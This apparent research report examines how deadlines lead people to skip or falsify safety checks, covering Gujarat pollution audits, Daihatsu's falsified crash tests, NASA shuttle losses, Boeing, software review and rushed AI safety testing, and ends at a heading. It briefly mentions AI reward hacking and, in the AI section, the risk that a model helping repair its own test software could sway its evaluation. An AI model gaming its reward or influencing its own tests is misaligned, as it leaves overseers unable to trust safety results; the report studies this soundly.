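*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state have had to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a strict auditor was likely to lose customers. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the cost of taking all the readings at most of them. Auditors had probably been inventing some of the numbers.

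The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and usually a small profit.
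- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

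Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the results for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
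|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particle limit, while the backchecks found 59% over it. The auditors must have been making up passes, because their readings bunched just under the limit and the backcheck readings did not. Both sets of readings would have bunched there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it.

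Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors. Even under the new system, auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the engineers found.

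The plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated drop was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

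The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. With honest readings, the worst polluters had a reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little.

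The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests it helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if the engineers started colluding with the auditors.

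### What other workplaces can copy

The parts of the Gujarat system support one another, so an employer that copies only one may gain little. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would win more business, even with backchecks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

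Unannounced backchecks are probably the easiest part to use elsewhere. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that none of them is repeated is only about 11%. An employer can therefore repeat a minority of checks and still make habitual falsification risky.

Surprise also matters because people can prepare for a test they know is coming. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have switched on their pollution controls or run their boilers more gently for the day. The auditor's reading would then have been accurate for that day but misleading about the plant's usual emissions. Carmakers have gone further and programmed vehicles to recognise an emissions test. An AI system can similarly learn to score well on its training signal in ways its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

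A backcheck works only if there is still something to measure. Engineers can sample a factory's waste water ten days later, and a second inspector can open up a repaired brake. Nobody can go back and hear whether a nurse asked about allergies, so a hospital would have to send observers into a random sample of operations, and staff may behave better while being watched. An employer can also plant a known fault and see whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version of this method. Planting faults would suit document reviews and parts inspections, as long as someone reliably removes them afterwards.

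Independent checkers are of limited use if nobody acts on what they find. The Gujarat regulator already had a record of punishing serious polluters, so the dirtiest plants had reason to expect penalties once it could trust the readings.

### Are imperfect measures better than none?

A manager could reply that an ambulance service with a flawed target is better than one with no target. Bevan and Hamblin's evidence gives this considerable support. Wales and Scotland adopted the same eight-minute target without public star ratings, and both were reaching fewer than 60% of life-threatening calls in time several years after England had met the target on average. Wales responded by lowering the target to 65% and then 60%. Inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic rewriting of response times in England had improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20%.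 That estimate covers only altered times and excludes any gains from reclassifying calls or starting the clock late, but it is hard to believe that those explain all of the remaining improvement.

Bevan and Hamblin also argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously. They conclude that governments should keep strong targets and build in defences against gaming from the start, which England failed to do.

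The objection is weaker for the old audits in Gujarat. A regulator who believed the auditors would have thought that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, when the true figure was 59%. In practice the regulator did not believe them and barely looked at the reports, so scrapping the audits would have saved the plants money and lost little information, although fixing them was better still.

Whether a flawed measure is worth pursuing also depends on how large its errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far stops helping the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are fairly common. If inspection scores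 are usually off by a few points, a company that keeps pushing for higher scores will mostly waste effort. If a few sites with excellent scores are extremely dangerous, the company could end up rewarding those sites and copying their methods.

One defence is to add a second measure that is closer to the goal. Bevan and Hamblin suggested counting how many patients' hearts started beating again after a cardiac arrest, because a service that recorded faster responses without reviving more people would have to explain why. England reformed its ambulance targets in 2017, partly to focus them on what happened to patients. But Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* pointed out that a crew could still meet the new targets by turning up and doing little. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath later told the House of Lords, in *Written evidence (AES0028)*, that response times still dominated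 how the health service judged ambulances.

People can game outcomes as well. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in 1989, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and by 1992 it had the lowest rate of any US state. But research cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that such reporting gives hospitals and surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. A surgeon who turns them away improves the published figures without operating any better, and the figures do not include the patients she refused.

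## Do the findings hold for engineers?

Engineers differ from truck drivers, food inspectors and ward staff in four ways that might make them less likely to skip or game safety checks. Their profession expects them to put safety first. They usually earn a salary, so they don't lose pay by spending an hour on a test. Their deadlines are months or years away, which gives them time to recover from a delay. They also know more about the hazard, so they should be harder to persuade that a check is pointless.

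Some of these differences could also have the opposite effect. Testing usually comes last in a long project, so every earlier delay can reduce the time left for it. An expert may feel qualified to decide that a check is unnecessary, as the experienced pharmacists did.

### Falsified safety tests at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, must show regulators that each new model passes safety and environmental tests before mass production. In April 2023, after an insider contacted an outside organisation, the company admitted that staff had tampered with cars for side-impact tests. It then appointed an independent committee of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official to investigate. Its *調査報告書* (Investigation Report, 2023) drew on interviews with 147 people and survey answers from 3,642 staff, nearly everyone the committee had asked.

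The committee found 174 more irregularities in 25 kinds of test, including front, side and rear crashes, pedestrian protection, seat belts, brakes and exhaust emissions.

| What staff did | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Put false information in the results sent to regulators | 143 | Reported figures for the driver's head restraint when they had tested only the passenger's |
| Altered the car or the test equipment | 28 | Set off airbags with a timer because the control unit that should detect the crash was not ready |
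| Changed or fabricated the original data | 3 | Lowered a chest measurement from above the 42 mm limit to 41.5 mm |

The original side-impact case involved the plastic lining of the front doors, which must not form dangerous sharp edges when it breaks. The rule set no numerical limit, so staff could not be sure of passing. They cut notches into the back of the lining to make it break cleanly. Before one test in April 2023, they heard that somebody had reported the practice. They fitted an unaltered lining for the government examiner to inspect, then cut notches in it before the test the next day.

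Other falsifications gained the company almost nothing. In one pedestrian test, the impact was slightly faster than the rules allowed. The higher speed made the test harder and the car still did well, but staff recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain. Other staff falsified the amount of liquid in the fuel tank because they wrongly thought the real amount broke the rules.

### Why Daihatsu's staff didn't ask for more time

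In 2011 Daihatsu launched the Mira e:S, a car it had developed unusually quickly, and the company's executives made fast development its main advantage over competitors. The summary *調査報告書（概要版）* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023) describes schedules that assumed every stage would go right. Styling decisions and design changes often took longer than planned, and postponing the sales date was close to impossible, so less time was left for certification, the last stage. Even when the deadline was long, the test staff ran short of time because other departments had already used up the margin.

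They also had few chances to pass, because each crash test destroys a car and the company limited the number of test cars to save money. It had cut the certification office's staff, which by 2015 was 43% of its 2009 level. Colleagues elsewhere took passing for granted. The committee's chair described the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*.

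Staff could have asked a manager for more time, but they expected this to make things worse. One employee told the committee that managers who heard about a problem would just answer "So?" and ask whether the work would still be on time. Survey respondents wrote that anyone who called a date impossible had to explain why, and how they would meet it anyway without extra people. Asking for a delay therefore used up some of the little time they had left.

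Colleagues might also berate them in meetings. One respondent suspected that the people who falsified tests cared less about keeping to the schedule than about avoiding the reprimand for missing it. If so, being on a salary does little to prevent falsification, because the penalty for delay was a reprimand rather than lost pay.

The committee found almost no sign that managers had ordered or knowingly tolerated the falsification. Most managers did not understand certification work and were too busy to learn, partly because a 2011 reorganisation had merged 15 technical departments into two. Employees used the company's internal reporting system 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, but the committee found no report that pointed to the falsification. In 2022 the auditors who ran the system sent back about 60% of the cases they pursued to the department concerned.

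### How long it went on

The earliest case dates from 1989. The latest happened on 9 May 2023, eleven days after the company's public admission, when an employee opened a car's rear door by mistake before checking that it had stayed shut in the crash test. With no time for another test, the person who wrote up the results recorded a pass because the opposite door had held.

Cases became more frequent from 2014, and the committee blames the drive to shorten development. But many of the cases were found when Daihatsu compared its test records with what it had sent to regulators, and it did this only for models in production or development in 2023. Older cases were therefore harder to find, and the true increase may have been smaller than it appears. The cases before 2011 show that the new schedules cannot be the only cause.

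Daihatsu's internal auditors examined certification in 2018 and concluded that there was no room for falsification. They had looked at rules, approvals and finished documents, but had not systematically compared the results sent to regulators with the laboratory's own reports. When the company made that comparison in 2023, it found one of the false crash results within weeks.

Executives had missed warnings as well. In a 2014 survey, many development staff complained that schedule and cost came before quality, but the results went no higher than department heads. After errors in certification documents in 2019 and 2020, two departments told top executives that fully fixing the process would require longer schedules, and the departments got two more weeks.

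### Were the cars unsafe?

Daihatsu retested or re-examined the affected models, and TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing company, reviewed its work. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that the cars met the legal standards in all but one case, and that the company knew of no accidents connected with that case. Japan's transport ministry ran its own checks, withdrew approval from three light-truck models in January 2024 and had cleared the others by April. Toyota and Daihatsu had restarted production of the first vans by then.

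The exception was the Daihatsu Cast, also sold as the Toyota Pixis Joy, whose doors might not unlock after a side collision. Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 of them in early 2024. This was one of the models whose airbags staff had set off with a timer, and Daihatsu found the door fault when it retested the car. A proper test in 2015 might have revealed the fault before anyone bought the car.

So the engineers were right that nearly all their models were safe, and their knowledge made it easier to justify the falsification. Staff who used the timer knew that an airbag had to go off by itself in a certification test, but thought the missing control unit would make no difference. The engineers were wrong about the Cast, though, and the purpose of the test was to find such exceptions.

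### Columbia and the space station deadline

Spaceflight engineers work more openly than Daihatsu's crash testers, and their managers can see the hazard too. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that this date encouraged managers to keep flying after foam struck a shuttle a few months before Columbia's last flight. When foam struck Columbia on that flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken from orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Managers gave less weight to the engineers' concerns than to their own belief that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle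 and their wish to stay on schedule.

Engineers also had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would act, when normally they had to show that it was safe. An unfinished check therefore counted as a pass, as it does when a patent examiner runs out of time.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, the chair of the investigation board, as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. An inquiry that interviewed only managers would have found no schedule pressure. But the workers' reports do not prove that pressure changed the decision, because managers who sincerely believed foam was harmless might have ignored the engineers even with a year to spare.

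### Vaughan's rival account of Challenger

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the pressure of an unrealistic flight schedule, and many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to launch on time.

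The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that enough safety margin remained, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk through NASA's official procedures. Each safe flight made slightly worse damage easier to accept the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody consciously broke a rule, because the rules allowed the group to keep redefining what was normal.

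In the popular account, managers skip a check because the delay penalty, D in the inequality from the start of this report, is large. In Vaughan's account, they skip it because the believed risk, r, has fallen so far that even a small delay seems not worth accepting. Easing the schedule would help in the first case but might do little in the second, where someone from outside the group would need to review all the accepted exceptions together.

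One way to tell the two apart is to see whether people hide what they do. NASA's engineers discussed the O-ring damage in formal reviews, which supports Vaughan. Daihatsu's staff concealed the notches from an examiner, so they knew they were breaking a rule. But some Daihatsu staff had inherited doubtful practices from their predecessors and no longer questioned them, much as Vaughan describes.

Vaughan thought the schedule mattered too. She argued that pressure to produce had become so ordinary at NASA that it influenced what evidence people accepted as good enough. She disagreed with the popular account mainly about whether managers knew they were doing wrong.

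### Missing records at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 operated by Alaska Airlines as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an exit. Factory workers had opened it the previous September so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

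Boeing's procedure required a record whenever workers removed such a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection. The NTSB found that nobody had made the record. In June 2025, it gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the procedure consistently. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem. The accident is therefore weak evidence about deadlines, since a worker who doesn't understand a procedure can miss a step even without deadline pressure.

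The evidence of deliberate shortcuts is stronger at Boeing's factory in South Carolina. In 2024 Boeing told the FAA that workers there might not have done required tests of electrical bonding where the 787's wings join the body. The head of the 787 programme told employees that several people had recorded the tests as done without doing them. The FAA opened an investigation into whether workers had falsified records.

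In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague was authorized to act on the FAA's behalf and had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The allegation comes from a proposed penalty and concerns one aircraft, but it describes deadline pressure on a safety check more directly than anything in the door plug case.

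After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, and the limit was still 42 at the start of 2026. Such a cap weakens the reward for hurrying, because a factory at its limit gains nothing by finishing more aircraft.

### Deadlines in software development

Programmers can take shortcuts that nobody notices for months. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin modelled salaried developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. He showed that adding slack to the schedule, as managers often do, does not always protect quality, and that a very aggressive deadline can sometimes eliminate shortcuts.

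This is possible because how much a missed deadline hurts a developer's career depends on how many colleagues also miss it. Suppose a shortcut always lets the developer meet the deadline, and the developer values the lost quality at 20 units.

| Invented deadline | Developers who would miss it without a shortcut | Career cost of missing it | Developers who take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 10% | 100 | 10% |
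| Tight | 50% | 40 | 50% |
| Nearly impossible | 90% | 10 | None |

Missing a generous deadline makes a developer look incompetent, so the few who run out of time take the shortcut. When nearly everyone is late, lateness is weak evidence of incompetence, so developers can take the time to do the work properly.

The result in Austin's model depends on managers accepting that most people will be late. Daihatsu also had aggressive deadlines, but its managers did not accept lateness, and the sales date made being late expensive for the whole company. A manager who copied only the model's tight schedule would get the worst outcome in the table, shown in the middle row.

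Experiments have found more favourable effects of time pressure. In 2014 Mika Mäntylä and colleagues reported a controlled experiment in which 54 students wrote software test cases and reviewed written requirements for faults. Under time pressure, the students got significantly more done per hour on both tasks. The researchers found no statistically significant drop in the overall quality of their work or in their motivation. They concluded that moderate pressure for short periods could be useful in simple, well-structured tasks.

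The experiment shows that testers, like the hospitals that met the four-hour target, can have slack to remove. But the students had no careers at stake and no reason to hide unfinished work. A small experiment can also miss a real drop in quality. Miikka Kuutila and colleagues' review, *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), covered about a hundred papers and found that most of the better studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure.

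### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year. He measured output by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program. A colleague normally reviews it before the author merges it into the main code.

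*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly number per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
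| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The developers do not seem to have gamed it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also wrote more new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase in output. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each one with colleagues in the same month. By their more cautious estimate, AI use raised a developer's output by 46%, so other changes at the company account for much of the doubling.

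Reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The multitask model predicts this, because the target counted output but not review.

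However, the study can't show that the target caused the decline in review, because everyone at the company had the same target and there was no comparison group. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, and rose as developers adopted the tools. A company that bought the same tools without setting a target might also have overwhelmed its reviewers.

Some evidence comes from outside the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused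 it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers in open-source projects did not explicitly review most pull requests written jointly by people and AI before closing them.

### What a steady revert rate can show

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. The share of reverts at He's company fell slightly, but it should have risen if the weaker reviews had let through many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all the researchers claim.

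A revert rate is a poor measure of rare, serious faults. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 of them, and weaker review then lets through one more dangerous fault each month. If somebody catches the fault and reverts the change, the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, which nobody would notice. The rate stays at 2.0% if nobody catches it.

Some faults may also stay in the code longer because fewer people are reading it, which would lower the revert rate for a while. Reviewing a random sample of old changes, including ones that only AI had reviewed, would give a better count of faults, as with the hospital's patient charts.

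### The trouble with studying failures

The reports on Daihatsu, NASA and Boeing show that salaried, highly trained people sometimes give up safety checks to meet a schedule. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators examined these organizations in response to something going wrong.

Investigations of companies that falsified tests also can't show how much a tight schedule raises the risk. Suppose 10 out of 100 engineering companies falsify tests, and investigators find tight schedules at 8 of the 10. To measure this, the investigators would also need to know how many of the other 90 companies had tight schedules.

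| Invented case | Falsifiers with tight schedules | Falsifiers with relaxed schedules |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 companies have tight schedules | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 40 of the 100 companies have tight schedules | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |

Schedules make no difference to risk in the top row, while a tight schedule goes with six times the risk in the bottom row. Investigators would write identical reports in both cases. Somebody would have to examine the companies where nothing went wrong to tell the cases apart, and accident boards have no reason to do that.

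People under investigation may also overstate the pressure they were under. A Daihatsu employee who falsified a result would rather blame the schedule than himself, and the investigation gave colleagues who disliked the schedule a chance to complain. But the committee heard the same complaints from many staff, most of whom had falsified nothing, which makes its account more credible.

Selection can mislead in the other direction too. Daihatsu falsified tests for 34 years before anyone outside found out, so some companies with clean records have probably not been caught. The software studies are less exposed to these problems because researchers did not choose their subjects after a disaster, but they measured ordinary quality rather than safety decisions such as whether to pass a car or launch a shuttle.

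### Giving tests to an independent authority

Since 2013, Daihatsu's safety department had developed the cars' crash protection, tested it and written up most of the results. The certification office, which should have rejected faulty documents, belonged to the development division and tried to help cars pass. In June 2023, the company moved that office into a new quality division and separated development from testing. The committee supported the change but warned that it might change little in practice. It recommended separate managers and workplaces, but also staff who knew the development work, because checkers who have no contact with the engineers can't advise them on the rules.

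The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a stronger separation, in which NASA would create a technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. This addresses both accounts of the shuttle accidents, because the authority would have no launch date to protect and could review exceptions that the engineers had grown used to.

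The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

Safety checkers also have to be independent in practice. The Boeing employee who was allegedly pressured to approve an aircraft had authority from the FAA but worked for Boeing, alongside people with a delivery date to meet. The same weakness could affect staff who test AI models before release if they work for the company that sets the launch date. Even an outside examiner can miss a lot. Daihatsu's staff cut the door linings after a government examiner had inspected them, and in other tests they put weights inside the doors without telling the examiner.

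A stricter checker may also change how people cheat. The committee noted that Daihatsu's staff had rarely needed to alter their original data, because nobody compared it with the results they submitted. Once somebody makes that comparison, staff have a reason to falsify the data as well. The committee therefore suggested unannounced checks, and possibly checks of the original measurements.

An independent tester can refuse to pass a car but cannot add time to the schedule for a retest. If Daihatsu kept its old schedules, its new quality division would have to choose between delaying a launch and giving in, while the whole company waited. The committee wanted schedules with enough slack to absorb a problem, and enough test cars that one failed crash test would not threaten the launch.

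## Safety testing at AI companies under release schedules

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly choose, run and interpret their own safety tests for new models, whereas Daihatsu had to satisfy a government examiner before it could sell a car. The AI companies' leaders also set the launch dates. Outsiders test some models, but Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

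### Quick tests and slow tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, separates automated tests from what it calls deep dives. An automated test scores the model on questions or tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and compares the score with a threshold OpenAI chose in advance. Deep dives include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, studies in biology laboratories and assessments by outside organisations. Every new frontier model goes through the automated tests, but OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a deep dive is needed.

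A company can speed up automated tests by running them on more computers. This doesn't work for a laboratory study that depends on how fast cells grow. Some steps also have to wait for others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes three teams reporting on the model's dangerous abilities and a fourth criticising their report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy then made the decision. If a test reveals a fault, staff also need time to fix the model and test it again.

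Staff can save time by testing unfinished versions of a model while training continues. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the highest score that any tested version had achieved, so an ability shown by an earlier version still counted if the final version scored lower. This is a cautious way to measure abilities, but it is less suited to safeguards, because an early version may refuse a dangerous request that the final one would answer.

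The quick tests are also becoming less informative. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it said its models now did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but good scores did not prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

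Tests of whether a model could automate AI research also could not easily rule out the next danger level for Opus 4.6, because its scores had roughly reached Anthropic's cutoff for doing so. The company relied instead on its impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Schedules that leave time only for quick tests mattered less when models scored low enough on those tests to rule out the danger.

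### What a delay costs an AI company

An announced launch date works like the deadline charge in the earlier example of a crew running late. Testing that finishes before the date carries no penalty, but testing that runs a day past it can mean cancelling an event and disappointing customers.

A company trying to release a model before a rival does faces a deadline it doesn't know in advance. Suppose it expects the rival to release a similar model at some point in the next 30 days, with every day equally likely. Each extra day of testing then adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of coming second. If the company only had to meet a fixed launch date three weeks away, it could run a two-week test without penalty.

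Pausing a large training run is expensive because it can leave chips idle. If a run uses 100,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each, idling them all costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. The company can probably reduce that cost by giving some of the chips other work. But when staff ask to stop training to investigate a problem, the pause is still expensive, and its cost is much easier to calculate than its benefit.

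### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into one week. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

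An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the testing team said that staff had completed all the tests on a compressed timeline, but that this was "just not the best way to do it" and OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that staff had to hurry. They disagree about whether the testing suffered, and neither side produced evidence of what a longer test would have found. The party invitations suggest that leaders assumed the model would pass, as Daihatsu's staff assumed their cars would pass crash tests. However, OpenAI was willing to delay part of the product, since it postponed GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests.

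### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its newest models, including o3. GPT-4, released in 2023, had undergone six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester from that report: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models, and the company answered that these were nearly identical to the released ones.

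The drop from six months to a few days does not show how much less testing OpenAI did. Automated tests may cover in a day what once took weeks. The two figures may also measure different things, since a company can test a model for months while giving each tester only a few days with it.

The Financial Times also reported a more specific complaint, that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to test how much they might help a determined attacker. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen material. OpenAI's safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Readers can check this in the safety report without relying on anonymous sources.

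Even so, the omission may have been a considered choice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated that same month, gives fine-tuning as an example of a test to run if the company will release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most attackers could not fine-tune a model that OpenAI kept on its own computers, but the test result would still matter if someone stole the weights.

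### Time pressure in the companies' own records

In the Opus 4.6 system card's section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic reports that staff who were short of time used the model extensively to repair the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a model with harmful goals could influence its own tests in this way. It added that if schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Developers at the company that doubled its output approved many more changes without comment, and the same habit would be more serious here because the code is part of a safety check.

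Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals. The second reason is partly circular because it relies in part on tests that the model may have helped to repair. An independent team could run backchecks like those in Gujarat by repeating a sample of the tests with software that the model had not touched.

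SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's model Astra before its public release in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio received four and cut back what it tested. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI models, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

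| Model | Anonymous testimony | Company's admission | Recorded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Safety staff felt pressed to meet the launch date | Compressed timeline | None |
| o3 (2025) | Days to test, and less thorough testing | Tests on near-final versions | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | None | Staff repaired tests under time pressure, using the model | None |
| Astra (2026) | None | None | 4 business days for SecureBio |

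There is fairly good evidence that AI companies hurry their safety tests, because two companies have admitted it and one evaluator has counted the days available for testing. There is much less evidence about how many hazards the tests miss as a result. Measuring this would require giving one team a week and another a month with the same model, then comparing the hazards they found.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

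The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It may do this only after rigorously confirming the facts, and it must meet further conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other company's and shares information to support this claim.

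Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

That condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other, because each has to stay above the other. It gives less protection against a third company that neglects safety. For example, if safeguards could be scored out of 100, two careful companies might score 90 and 80 while a third releases an equally dangerous model at 30. If both careful companies had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 31 if it judged that its own drop would add little risk.

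The argument might hold for deliberate misuse, since a criminal who can get help from the third company's model gains little from two more. It is weaker for unintended harm, because a rival's poorly controlled model does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to cause an accident. The framework's clause covers both kinds of danger.

Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard without the public announcement that the clause requires.

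### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

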